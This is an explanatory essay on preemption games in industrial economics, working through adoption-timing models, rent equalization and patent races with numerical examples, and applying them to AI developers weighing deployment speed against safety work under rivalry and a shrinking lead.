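# Preemption games: does fear of being beaten cause premature adoption, and does a shrinking AI lead do the same?

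## Choosing when to adopt, and what counts as too early

In a preemption game, players choose when to move, and each gains by waiting but gains more by moving just before its rival. Economists who study industries use these games to explain when firms adopt a new technology, and especially why a firm might adopt it sooner than is best for the firm. More recently, some have applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence companies, where the move may be releasing a powerful system and the reason to wait is to finish making it safe.

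### One firm and a falling cost

Firms are often slow to adopt even profitable technologies. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. No major American producer installed one until 1964. The furnaces made up 12.2 percent of the country's steel capacity in 1968 and about 80 percent by 1980.

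Delay of this kind can be sensible. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, described the trade-off. A firm that waits forgoes the extra profit the technology would bring, but it may pay less to buy the technology and to adjust its operations. As an invented example, suppose a new process costs $200 million today, the cost falls at a rate of 20 percent a year, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the process would add $10 million a year to profit. When the cost has reached $c$, waiting saves money at a yearly rate of $0.20c$ from the fall in price plus $0.05c$ in interest on money not yet spent. The firm should wait as long as $0.25c$ is more than $10 million, which means until the cost falls to $40 million, after about eight years. Milliou and Petrakis (2009), in *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition*, state the general rule that the best date to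 adopt is when the extra profit from adopting equals the saving from waiting a moment longer.

In this example, adopting after four years would also make money. It would be worth about $90 million to the firm in today's dollars, compared with $107 million for adopting after eight. So a firm can adopt too early and still make a profit, but here it would make about $17 million less than by waiting until year eight.

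A second reason to wait, besides price, is that a firm may not know whether the technology works. In a model by Richard Jensen that Hoppe describes, good and bad news about an innovation arrives over time, and the firm adopts only once its confidence passes a threshold. If adoption is hard to undo, being able to decide after more news arrives is valuable in itself. Economists call this the option value of waiting.

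### Adding a rival

Now suppose two firms sell competing products, and each earns $20 million a year with the old process. The first to adopt is the leader and the second is the follower. If only the leader has adopted, it earns $30 million and the follower earns $14 million. Once both have adopted, each earns $23 million. The leader's gain from adopting first is $10 million a year, as before, but now the follower loses $6 million a year. This is called business stealing, because one firm's adoption takes profit from the other, whether or not it changes when the other adopts. The follower would gain $9 million a year by catching up, slightly less than the leader gained by going first, so it waits until the cost has fallen to $36 million, about half a year after the leader adopts.

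Going first is an advantage here, but not in every model. In Marco Mariotti's model, also in Hoppe's survey, the first adoption reveals to everyone whether the technology is any good, so each firm would rather the other adopt first. This kind of timing contest is called a waiting game, or war of attrition. *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) relays the observation that preemption games and wars of attrition are essentially one game with opposite payoffs, since the highest reward goes to the first mover in a preemption game and to the last in a war of attrition.

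To predict what the firms will do, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each firm, such that no firm could do better by changing its own plan while the others kept theirs. An equilibrium can still be bad for every firm.

The equilibrium depends heavily on whether the firms can precommit, meaning they fix their adoption dates in advance and neither can respond to what the other does. If they can, one firm in the example adopts at about 8.0 years and the other at 8.6. The leader does better, but the follower would gain almost nothing by adopting just before it, because the leader would still adopt at 8.0 years and catch up at once.

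Without the commitment, a firm can gain by adopting first. Once its rival has adopted, the other firm does best to wait until 8.6 years instead of adopting at 8.0, which gives the leader about half a year alone with the new process. Because both firms know this, each has reason to adopt slightly before the other, and the first adoption happens earlier. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms the threat of preemption can leave the leader no better off than the follower, a result called rent equalization.

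Which assumption is more realistic depends on the technology. Milliou and Petrakis point out that a fixed date is believable only if changing plans would be prohibitively expensive, or if firms learn of each other's moves very late. A fixed date is more realistic for a half-built steelworks than for a software release.

### Too early for whom?

"Premature" means earlier than some benchmark, and the literature uses at least three. One is the firm's stand-alone date, which it would choose if no rival could move before it. Another is the date best for all the firms jointly, as if they had a common owner. A third is the date best for society, including buyers and anyone else affected.

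The same adoption can be too early by one benchmark but not by another. Suppose the first adoption in the example also lowers prices, which is worth $9 million a year to buyers. The timing rule is still to wait until a quarter of the cost equals the yearly gain, and only the gain changes.

| Benchmark | Yearly gain from the first adoption | Best date |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | $10 million | 8.0 years |
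| Both firms jointly | $4 million ($10 million less the follower's loss of $6 million) | 12.6 years |
| Society | $13 million (the firms' $4 million plus the buyers' $9 million) | 6.7 years |

A leader that adopts at 8.0 years has chosen the best time for itself. That is more than four years too early for the two firms combined, because most of the leader's gain comes at its rival's expense, and more than a year too late for society. If fear of the rival had pushed the leader to adopt at seven years, that would have been too early for the leader and for the two firms combined, but still too late for society. Adopting at five years would have been too early by all three standards.

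Milliou and Petrakis find much the same pattern in a model of two firms. When the firms can commit to adoption dates in advance, the first adoption always comes later than is best for society, because the adopter cannot capture all the benefit of its lower costs. It comes too early when the firms cannot commit and their products are close substitutes. The recommended policy is therefore to subsidize the first adopter in the first case and tax it in the second. So a finding that preemption sped up adoption doesn't establish whether it harmed anyone outside the industry.

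Authors also use different benchmarks for what counts as too early. Mason and Weeds (2000), in *Networks, Options and Preemption*, measure prematurity against the date the firms would choose if they cooperated. In their model, a leader adopts on exactly that date if its role is guaranteed, but too early if it must compete for the role. The stand-alone and joint dates coincide there because the firms are entering a new market, so a leader that enters sooner takes no existing profit from the follower. The two dates differ when firms have existing business to lose, as the table shows.

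### What an AI developer adopts

A steelmaker adopts a furnace by installing it. For an AI developer, at least three different steps could count as adoption, and models of AI competition differ in which one they use.

The most obvious form of adoption is public release. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, treats the move as deploying artificial general intelligence, a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks. But a company can also use a model without releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. A firm may therefore benefit from a model, and run risks with it, before releasing it to customers.

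The third candidate is the decision to train the next model at all. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), all the danger comes from developing the technology, and a firm that stops developing can keep earning from what it has already built at no further risk. A proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also focuses on this decision. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he proposes that labs adopt common limits, based partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text. Labs would promise to stay below each limit until they had made a set amount of progress in understanding their models and monitoring what they do.

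These are separate decisions in practice too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that the options under debate were to keep future frontier models for internal use, to offer narrower products with limited outside access, or to stop training more powerful models. A firm that took the first option would hold back on release while perhaps racing ahead on the other two steps.

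Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows for danger from more than one of these steps. The paper uses a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. One part of Gan's hazard comes from using a model of a given capability and builds up month by month. The other comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows and builds up with each gain in capability.

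### What gets cheaper with waiting

In the steel example, the price of the equipment fell. For an AI developer, the most important factor here is the expected harm from something going wrong, which testing and safety work can reduce. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that this risk depends on what safeguards developers build, how they test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

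In Tan's formula, a developer who spends time $\tau$ on safety research before deploying has a safe system with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\lambda$ is the speed of learning. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 a year, the chance of a safe system is 39 percent after one year of work, 63 percent after two and 86 percent after four. Each extra year adds less to that chance than the one before, so eventually the profit lost by waiting outweighs the safety gained, much as it did with the furnace.

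The formula assumes that a developer learns while it waits, but one that merely sat on a finished model would learn little. Gan's model is more careful, because safety knowledge grows faster in it when a lab gives more computing power to safety research. In his illustrative scenario, a year of such research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But a lab that slows down also spends more months at each level with the models it already has in use, and under some assumptions the risk from this extra exposure outweighs the benefit of the knowledge gained.

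The three benchmarks also apply to AI, but an AI firm may adopt earlier than society would want, rather than later. In the steel example, the people outside the firms were buyers who wanted the new process sooner. With a dangerous AI system, many of the people outside the firm would bear part of the harm from an accident, so a developer that counts only its own losses will wait less time than they would want. In Tan's model, the social planner counts the harm of a catastrophe to both players, while each player counts only its own. Gan compares racing labs with a common rule that serves the labs' joint interest, and says this rule is not a social optimum because it leaves out the benefit to consumers and the losses of everyone else.

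Some heads of AI companies have said, in effect, that they are moving faster than is in their joint interest. Fudenberg and Koh open with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favor a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Although such remarks don't commit anyone to a pause, they are consistent with firms that would each like to wait but won't do so alone.

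### A lead that is expected to shrink

The discussion so far concerns a rival that might move first. An AI developer that is ahead can also worry that its lead will shrink. Suppose it is twelve months ahead of its nearest competitor and could spend six of them on testing. Even if the gap narrows to three months during that time, the developer will still deploy first, so it will not have been preempted. But it will have three months to itself instead of the twelve it might have had, and some would say it should use its lead before losing it.

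People who worry about AI races often conflate this argument with the one about preemption. But a firm that fears being beaten compares leading with following, while a firm with a shrinking lead compares leading now with leading later by a smaller margin. The shrinking lead may also push a firm to deploy before its stand-alone date, depending on what it loses by waiting and whether deploying sooner would preserve any of the lead.

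## The basic model: how the threat of a rival moving first brings adoption forward

### Dates fixed in advance

The theory starts with Reinganum's 1981 model. Two identical firms use the same process and earn the same profit. A cheaper process comes onto the market, and each firm must immediately commit to an adoption date.

In Hoppe's statement of the model, a firm's yearly profit depends only on who has adopted so far. Write $\pi_0$ for each firm's profit before anyone adopts, $\pi_L$ for the profit of a firm that has adopted alone, $\pi_F$ for the profit of its rival in the meantime, and $\pi_B$ for each firm's profit once both have adopted. Reinganum assumed that

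$$\pi_L > \pi_B > \pi_0 > \pi_F > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_L - \pi_0 > \pi_B - \pi_F .$$

So a firm does best when it alone has the new process and worst when only its rival has it. The first firm to adopt also gains more by adopting than the second does. The established firms in the earlier example, which each earn $20 million a year before adoption, meet both conditions.

The price of adopting, $c(t)$, falls over time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and it begins too high for either firm to adopt at once. If one firm adopts at $T_1$ and the other at a later date $T_2$, and the interest rate is $r$, the first firm's payoff in today's money is

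$$\int_0^{T_1} \pi_0 e^{-rt}\,dt + \int_{T_1}^{T_2} \pi_L e^{-rt}\,dt + \int_{T_2}^{\infty} \pi_B e^{-rt}\,dt - c(T_1)e^{-rT_1}.$$

The second firm's payoff has $\pi_F$ in place of $\pi_L$ in the middle term, and its cost is $c(T_2)e^{-rT_2}$. Each firm picks the date that makes its own payoff largest, taking the other's date as given. That yields two conditions:

$$\pi_L - \pi_0 = r\,c(T_1) - c'(T_1), \qquad \pi_B - \pi_F = r\,c(T_2) - c'(T_2).$$

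This twice applies the rule for a firm with no rivals. The left side is the yearly gain from adopting, and the right side is the yearly saving from waiting. The first adopter has more to gain, so it stops waiting while the price is still higher.

In a simpler case, two firms are thinking of entering a new market, where they earn nothing until they enter. A firm alone in the market earns $10 million a year, and once both are in, each earns $4 million. Entry costs $120 million today, the cost falls at a rate of 20 percent a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Waiting therefore saves money at a yearly rate of 30 percent of the current cost. A firm that expects to be alone should enter when that saving has fallen to $10 million a year, the profit it loses by waiting. This happens after 6.40 years, when the cost is $33.3 million. A firm that expects to share the market should wait until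 the cost falls to $13.3 million, after 10.99 years.

No common entry date is stable, even though the firms are identical. If both planned to enter before 10.99 years, either could do better by waiting, since it would give up only $4 million a year and save more than that on the cost. If both planned to enter after 6.40 years, either could do better by going slightly earlier and earning at a rate of $10 million a year while alone. These two ranges cover every date, so the stable outcome is for one firm to enter at 6.40 years and the other at 10.99. The first ends up with $15.1 million in today's money and the second with $8.9 million. The model doesn't determine which firm goes first.

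As with the established firms, the second firm can't profit by committing to a date just before the first firm's. The first would still arrive on schedule, and each would make only about $3.5 million.

Reinganum's companion paper, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981), found that identical firms still adopt one after another when there are many of them, even infinitely many, if the technology is worth less the more firms already have it. She attributed the spread of dates purely to strategic behavior. Milliou and Petrakis, following an observation by the economist Herman Quirmbach, instead attribute it to the shrinking gain from each further adoption together with the falling cost. Their account seems better, because neither firm reacts to anything when dates are fixed, and a single owner would also stagger the dates. An owner of both established firms in the earlier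 example would have one adopt at 12.6 years and the other at 16.1.

### When each firm can react to the other

Fudenberg and Tirole kept the firms and the falling cost but dropped the commitment. In their version, each firm sees at once when the other adopts and can respond immediately. Adoption is still irreversible.

It is easiest to solve this game from the end. Once one firm has adopted, the other has no rival left to beat and simply picks its best date. In the market-entry example that is 10.99 years, however early the leader moved. Both firms' payoffs then depend on a single number, the date $t$ of the first adoption. Let $L(t)$ be the payoff of the firm that adopts at that date and $F(t)$ the payoff of the firm that follows at $T_2$. For any $t$ before $T_2$,

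$$L(t) = \int_0^{t} \pi_0 e^{-rs}ds + \int_t^{T_2} \pi_L e^{-rs}ds + \int_{T_2}^{\infty} \pi_B e^{-rs}ds - c(t)e^{-rt},$$

$$F(t) = \int_0^{t} \pi_0 e^{-rs}ds + \int_t^{T_2} \pi_F e^{-rs}ds + \int_{T_2}^{\infty} \pi_B e^{-rs}ds - c(T_2)e^{-rT_2}.$$

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, work out the case in which firms earn nothing before adopting. With the numbers of the market-entry example, and counting in millions, their formulas give

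$$L(t) = 100e^{-0.1t} - 120e^{-0.3t} - 20, \qquad F(t) = 8.9 .$$

The leader's payoff depends heavily on when it adopts, but the follower's payoff is constant because the follower has no existing business in this market for the leader to take.

| First adoption (years) | Price the leader pays ($ million) | Leader's payoff ($ million) | Follower's payoff ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 80.4 | −4.0 | 8.9 |
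| 3.00 | 65.9 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| 3.58 | 58.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 5.00 | 44.1 | 13.9 | 8.9 |
| 6.40 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 8.9 |
| 8.00 | 24.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| 10.99 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

A firm that enters first at two years loses money because the entry cost is still high. As the cost falls, entering first becomes more attractive until 6.40 years. After that it becomes less attractive, because the follower enters at 10.99 years regardless, and a later leader has the market to itself for less time.

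The plan that was stable with fixed dates had firm A entering at 6.40 years and firm B at 10.99. Now B can do better by entering a day before A, because A will see that the market is occupied and delay its own entry until 10.99 years. B then gets almost $15.1 million instead of $8.9 million, and A gets the $8.9 million. With fixed dates, entering just before A would have earned B only $3.5 million.

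A can foresee this, so it would plan to enter a day before B's new date, and B can foresee that too. The same reasoning applies to any date at which leading pays more than following. For example, if a firm planned to enter at five years, its rival could make $13.9 million by entering just before it.

The undercutting stops at 3.58 years, the earliest date at which leading pays as much as following. A firm that led at three years would make only $5.3 million, so each firm would rather let its rival go first. In equilibrium, one firm enters at 3.58 years and the other at 10.99. Hoppe notes that two identical firms are equally likely to be the leader.

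The undercutting takes place only in the firms' reasoning. An observer would see one firm enter early and the other much later. The first firm enters at 3.58 years even though the payoff from leading is still rising. It would gain by waiting if its rival waited too. But if it hesitates, its rival will enter first, and it will make the follower's $8.9 million, which is no more than it makes by entering at 3.58 years.

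### What the leader gives up

The leader in this example pays $58.7 million to enter instead of $33.3 million, and gets 2.8 more years of profit. In present value, the extra profit is worth $17.2 million and the extra cost is $23.5 million, so the leader's payoff falls from $15.1 million to $8.9 million, the same as the follower's. This equality of payoffs is called rent equalization, and the leader's $6.2 million loss is called rent dissipation.

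Equal payoffs need not be zero payoffs. Both firms still make $8.9 million from the new market. What disappears is the whole advantage of being first. One can see this in the condition that fixes the preemption date, which Milliou and Petrakis give in a slightly different form:

$$\int_{T_1}^{T_2} (\pi_L - \pi_F)\,e^{-rs}ds = c(T_1)e^{-rT_1} - c(T_2)e^{-rT_2}.$$

The left side is how much more the leader earns than the follower while it is ahead. The right side is the extra cost of adopting at the leader's date instead of the follower's. In the market-entry example both sides come to $36.6 million, so the extra cost of entering early cancels out everything the leader earns in more than seven years alone in the market.

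A firm that faces no threat of preemption compares its profit after adopting with its current profit, $\pi_L - \pi_0$. A firm in a preemption contest instead compares its profit from leading with its profit from following, $\pi_L - \pi_F$, so it also counts the business it would lose if its rival went first. For the two established firms in the earlier example, the first difference is 10 million dollars a year and the second is 16 million.

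When the two firms fix their adoption dates in advance, the first adopts at 8.0 years, and the firms are worth $416 million and $414 million, counting all their future profits in today's money. When they can react to each other, the first adopts at 3.5 years and each firm is worth about $393 million. That is less than the $400 million each would have been worth if nobody had invented the new process, even though both firms make a sensible decision given what the other will do.

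How hard the firms compete in the product market also affects when they adopt. Milliou and Petrakis compare firms that set prices with firms that set quantities, usually a gentler form of competition. The yearly difference between leading and following is the same in both cases, but a follower facing price competition gains less from catching up, so it adopts later. The leader can then expect to stay ahead longer, which makes the lead worth more, and the race to get it brings the first adoption forward.

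One restrictive assumption of the 1985 model, as Smirnov and Wait (2013) point out in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, is that profits depend on which firms have adopted but not on how long ago they did so. A leader that builds up loyal customers while it is the only adopter would keep some advantage after the follower adopts, and the simple formulas leave that out.

### Waiting together

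Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, adoption at the preemption date is not the only possible outcome. Both firms can also adopt together at a late date, with neither having a reason to adopt sooner.

The two established firms are in this position. If both wait until year 14, when the cost of the new process has fallen to about $12 million, each is worth about $424 million. A firm that moved earlier would do best to adopt at 8.0 years, but it would then be worth only $416 million, because it would pay a high price for the process and its rival would follow about half a year later. So each firm waits, without needing a promise from the other. Any common adoption date between about 8.6 and 14.1 years is stable in the same way, though 14.1 is the best for the firms.

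Hendricks (1992) says in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* that this outcome is likely when a follower would respond without a long delay. In simulations by Milliou and Petrakis, the outcome was always possible when the new process cut costs only a little. When the process cut costs moderately, the outcome was possible only if the two firms' products were different enough.

Late joint adoption also requires that the firms already earn profit that a rival's adoption would reduce. An established firm that has fallen behind follows quickly because catching up wins back lost business, which is worth $9 million a year. But if neither firm has adopted, joint adoption raises each firm's profit by only $3 million a year, so they can wait a long time.

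In the market-entry example, neither firm has an existing profit to protect. A firm gains $4 million a year whether it enters second or at the same time as its rival. The best date for entering together is therefore the one a follower would choose, 10.99 years, at which each firm makes $8.9 million. But either firm could make $15.1 million by entering first at 6.40 years, so they would not both wait that long. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler note that the same is true whenever a firm's profit before adopting is constant, whatever its level, because a rival's adoption then does not reduce that profit.

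Existing profit alone doesn't make late joint adoption stable, however. Steg's *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) gives two numerical versions of the 1985 model, in which adoption initially costs 1. In the first, the firms earn nothing before adoption, a sole adopter earns 0.03 a year, and each firm earns 0.012 a year once both have adopted. Late joint adoption is not stable in this version. In the second, where it is stable, each firm earns 0.006 a year before anyone adopts and a sole adopter earns 0.022. But if the existing profit is added to the first version and a sole adopter still earns 0.03, a firm does better by adopting before its rival.

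Where waiting together is an equilibrium, preemption is one too, and theorists disagree about how to choose between them. Smirnov and Wait report Fudenberg and Tirole's view that firms would settle on the equilibrium that is best for both. That is plausible for two firms that know each other's business well, but it requires trust. If one of the established firms waits for year 14 and the other adopts after five years, the firm that waits is worth about $400 million, $7 million less than if it had been the early adopter. A firm that doubts its rival may not want to risk waiting.

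### A correction to the 1985 paper

The undercutting argument doesn't address what happens if both firms want to enter at 3.58 years. They might do so at the same instant, and each would then lose about $13 million. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler rule this out by assuming that when several firms try to adopt at the same moment, a lottery picks one of them, and the others may then reconsider.

Fudenberg and Tirole used a subtler device, in which the firms adopt with some probability at each moment. Write $M(t)$ for each firm's payoff if both adopt together at $t$. At any date when leading beats following, and nobody has yet moved, each firm adopts with probability

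$$\alpha(t) = \frac{L(t) - F(t)}{L(t) - M(t)},$$

and if neither does, they try again without any time passing. Suppose the firms in the market-entry example had somehow reached year five without either entering. The probability would be 30 percent in each round. The chance that both eventually entered in the same round would be about 18 percent, at a loss of $2.5 million each. Averaged over all the possibilities, each firm could expect exactly the follower's $8.9 million. So a firm gains nothing by letting the date slip past 3.58 years in the hope of leading later. At 3.58 years itself the probability is zero, and the danger of a collision vanishes.

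This device was meant to describe a game in which the firms decide at separate but very closely spaced moments, but the 1985 paper did not prove that it does. Steg (2016) proved it in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (journal version 2018). He showed that a game with separate decision dates has exactly one equilibrium in which both firms behave alike, and that this equilibrium approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's preemption outcome as the dates get closer together. In other equilibria, the firms behave differently and take turns having the chance to adopt.

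Steg also showed that Fudenberg and Tirole were wrong to claim that preemption is the only other equilibrium when late joint adoption is possible. There are also equilibria in which the firms plan to adopt together late, but from some earlier date each has a small chance of adopting at any given moment. The risk of becoming the follower cancels out the gain from waiting, so each firm does equally well by adopting or waiting. If this risk began in year five, each of the two established firms could expect to be worth about $407 million, which is more than under preemption but less than if both were certain to wait until year 14.

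The correction does not affect the market-entry example, because joint waiting is not possible there. Under the correction, firms with existing profits to protect have more possible outcomes than the 1985 paper identified, including some in which they lose only part of the gains from waiting.

### More than two firms

Rent equalization holds with two firms, but Fudenberg and Tirole stated that it does not always hold with more. With two firms, the leader's payoff rises smoothly as the cost falls, so it must match the follower's at some date, and undercutting leads back to that date. With three firms, the first adoption starts a new contest between the other two. A small change in the date of the first adoption can change the outcome of that contest, for example from a rush to a long wait, which makes the payoffs jump.

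If the leader's payoff jumps from below the follower's to above it, there may be no date at which the two are equal. Smirnov and Wait show that, even with two firms, the first adoption can happen at the jump, with the leader earning more than the follower, because adopting any earlier would earn the leader much less.

A simpler failure occurs when adoption is already attractive on the day the technology appears. If the market in the example opened only in year five, when entry costs $44.1 million, the first firm to enter would make $13.9 million and its rival $8.9 million. The rival could not undercut the leader by entering earlier, because the market would not yet have been open.

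Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler prove that payoffs stay equal for any number of firms if adopting on the first day is too expensive and each firm's profit before adopting is constant. The second condition removes the jumps, because a firm that has not yet adopted loses nothing when others do. Their method makes it easy to add a third firm to the market-entry example. If each firm would earn $2 million a year once all three had entered, the first firm enters at 4.7 years, the second at 8.6 and the last at 14.5, and each makes only $3.1 million.

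So the extra rival reduces every firm's payoff by about two-thirds, yet the first firm enters later than it does with two firms, when it enters at 3.58 years. The second firm now has a rival to beat, so it enters earlier, which shortens the leader's time alone and makes leading less valuable. With other numbers, this effect is strong enough that several firms adopt at once.

### Whether the customers benefit

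The leader in the market-entry example enters almost three years earlier than is best for it. Whether that is also too early for society depends on how much buyers gain. If the demand curve is a straight line, buyers gain half as much from a single seller as the seller earns in profit, or $5 million a year here. Society then gains $15 million a year from the first entry, and the best date for society is after 4.4 years, when the entry cost has fallen to $50 million.

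Under preemption, the first firm therefore adopts 0.8 years too early for society, while with fixed dates it adopts 2.0 years too late. Compared with the best date, society loses $0.7 million in today's money under preemption and $3.1 million with fixed dates. Fear of the rival leaves the leader $6.2 million worse off and buyers $8.6 million better off.

The established firms give the opposite result. The best date for society for the first adoption is 6.7 years. The first firm adopts at 8.0 years with fixed dates, which costs society about $1.4 million, and at 3.5 years with preemption, which costs about $14 million. Much of these firms' incentive to hurry comes from taking business from rivals, which has no value to society as a whole.

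Late joint adoption is best for the firms but not for their customers. Milliou and Petrakis find that, unless the new process cuts costs very deeply, joint adoption comes later than even the second firm should adopt. A regulator that wanted to protect buyers would not want the firms to trust each other to wait.

The second firm can also adopt at the wrong time for society, but preemption isn't the cause, since the follower adopts at the same date whether or not the firms can commit. Petrakis (1994), in *Technology Diffusion in a Differentiated Industry*, explains why the date can be too late or too early. If the two products are very different, the second firm is almost a monopolist in its own market. It waits too long because part of the benefit of its lower costs goes to its buyers. If the products are close substitutes, the leader already makes most of the industry's output by the cheaper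 process, so society gains little when the second firm modernizes its small share. But the second firm wins back many customers by adopting, so it adopts too soon, unless the new process cuts costs so much that buyers also gain a lot from the second adoption.

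## Being ahead with a lead that is expected to shrink

In the basic model the two firms are identical, so neither has a lead. Most real rivals are unequal. One may have lower adoption costs or have started its research sooner, and the firm behind may be catching up.

### A rival with higher costs

In the market-entry example, entry costs each firm $120 million today, and the threat of preemption brings the first entry forward from 6.40 years to 3.58. Now suppose entry would cost the rival $180 million today but still cost the stronger firm $120 million, with everything else unchanged.

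The stronger firm needs to know the earliest date at which the rival would rather lead than follow. Before that date, a threat by the rival to enter first isn't credible, because the rival would make more by waiting to be second. As a follower it would enter after 13.01 years and make $7.3 million in today's money. If it led at date $t$, the stronger firm would follow at 10.99 years, and the rival would make, in millions,

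$$100e^{-0.1t} - 180e^{-0.3t} - 20 .$$

This first reaches $7.3 million at 6.80 years. The stronger firm would enter earlier, at 6.40 years, even without a rival, so the rival doesn't affect its timing.

If the rival's cost starts at $150 million instead, the rival can first credibly enter at 5.21 years. The stronger firm must enter just before that, more than a year earlier than it would like.

| Rival's initial cost ($ million) | Rival's first credible date (years) | Stronger firm enters (years) | Stronger firm's payoff ($ million) | Rival's payoff ($ million) | Stronger firm's loss from hurrying ($ million) |
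|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 6.80 | 6.40 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 0 |
| 150 | 5.21 | 5.21 | 16.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| 120 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

Rent equalization depends on the firms being equal. When the rival's cost starts at $150 million, the stronger firm hurries but still makes twice as much as the rival. If the rival's cost starts above about $173 million, the stronger firm can ignore the rival. Above about $207 million, the rival would never want to go first.

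A shrinking lead doesn't always bring adoption forward. If the stronger firm expected its rival's initial cost to be $200 million and it turns out to be $180 million, the stronger firm doesn't change its timing. If it turns out to be $150 million, the stronger firm enters 1.2 years sooner, even though it is still ahead and still enters first. Most of the damage from a shrinking lead comes when the firms are nearly equal.

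In AI, a rival that takes less of the expected harm from an unsafe system into account has less reason to wait. A company with the better technology could therefore be the weaker firm in this example if its rival is more willing to take risks.

### Head starts in research

In the market-entry example, the technology already exists and the firms only have to buy it. When firms are still developing a technology, one can be ahead of another. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* how large a head start must be to end the race.

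In their first model, two firms look for the same patentable discovery. A firm's chance of finding it in any month rises with the total time it has spent looking, and neither firm can speed up its search. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to search alone, but if both searched until one succeeded, each would lose money on average. One firm starts slightly earlier.

The later firm then drops out immediately, however small the head start. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit from continuing even against a competitor. From then on it would certainly stay, and the later firm, still expecting a loss, would have to quit. Because the later firm can foresee this, it drops out at the start, even though discovery is partly luck and it could have won.

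The result depends on the rival being unable to overtake the leading firm in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues call such overtaking leapfrogging, and their second model allows it by splitting research into two stages. A rival that is behind in the first stage may get lucky and finish it first, and the firm that was ahead may then quit. Depending on costs and probabilities, the rival gives up at the start, competes for a limited time, or stays in unless the leading firm finishes the first stage early.

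In the third model, progress does not depend on luck. Each firm must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period it can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it learns what its rival did only after the period ends. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has taken more steps in total wins, and if they are tied, each has an even chance of winning.

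Suppose the patent is worth 100, taking one step costs 5 and hurrying, which means taking two steps, costs 20. The firm ahead has one step left and its rival has two. If the firm ahead takes only one step, the rival can tie by hurrying. If the firm ahead hurries, it wins for certain. Neither firm can settle on a predictable plan, because the other would take advantage of it. In equilibrium, the firm ahead hurries with probability 60 percent, while the rival gives up with probability 70 percent and otherwise hurries. The expected payoff is 80 for the firm ahead and zero for the rival. If each had one step left, both would hurry and each would have an expected payoff of 30.

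A rival that is two or more steps behind always gives up, and the firm ahead finishes at the slow, cheap pace. When its lead shrinks from two steps to one, the firm ahead often speeds up, even though it is still ahead. A bigger prize makes both firms try harder only when the gap is less than two steps. If the firms learned of each other's progress twice as fast, the rival would compete only when it was half as far behind. If they learned of it instantly, any lead would end the race, as in the first model.

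AI development looks more like the third model than the first. Companies don't see each other's unreleased systems, and the gap is hard to measure even from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A developer that can't tell whether it is one step ahead or three has less reason to relax. Fudenberg and colleagues offered their models as examples rather than a general theory. They also warned against relying on their result that the firm behind can expect no profit, since it can expect one if there is enough uncertainty and news arrives slowly enough.

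A research lead can also shrink because the firm ahead cuts its spending. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares the firm ahead in the simplest races to a sailing boat that blocks its rivals' wind. It doesn't need to put up more sail, only to make sure that nobody passes. But he also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's chance of success depends on everything it has learned so far as well as on current spending. In these, a firm that already knows a lot may spend less and rely on what it knows, while the firm behind spends more to catch up.

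### Paying to stay first

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that an established firm may value first place more than a newcomer does. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and somebody is about to patent a competing process. If a newcomer gets the patent, it will earn 40 a year and the monopolist's profit will fall to 40. The newcomer would pay up to 40 a year for the patent, but the monopolist would pay up to 60 to avoid losing that much. The monopolist outbids the newcomer whenever competition would reduce the industry's total profit.

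The monopolist may then leave the patent unused. *Entry* (Rasmusen, 2003) gives the example of the American Romanoff Caviar Company, which said in 1976 that it had developed synthetic caviar but would not sell it in the United States unless the Soviet Union sold its own first. The synthetic product would have cost a quarter as much as real caviar and taken sales from it. In Rasmusen's model, spending on research improves a firm's chance of winning the patent but does not guarantee it, and the winner must pay to bring the new product to market. If the new product is worth less than the old one after that expense, the incumbent spends more on research than the newcomer and shelves the patent if it wins. Otherwise the two spend the same amount.

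So a firm can pay heavily to stay ahead without adopting anything early. An AI developer could likewise train a stronger model and hold it back. But a patent keeps rivals out even if its owner never uses it, whereas the developer stays ahead only until someone else trains a model as good.

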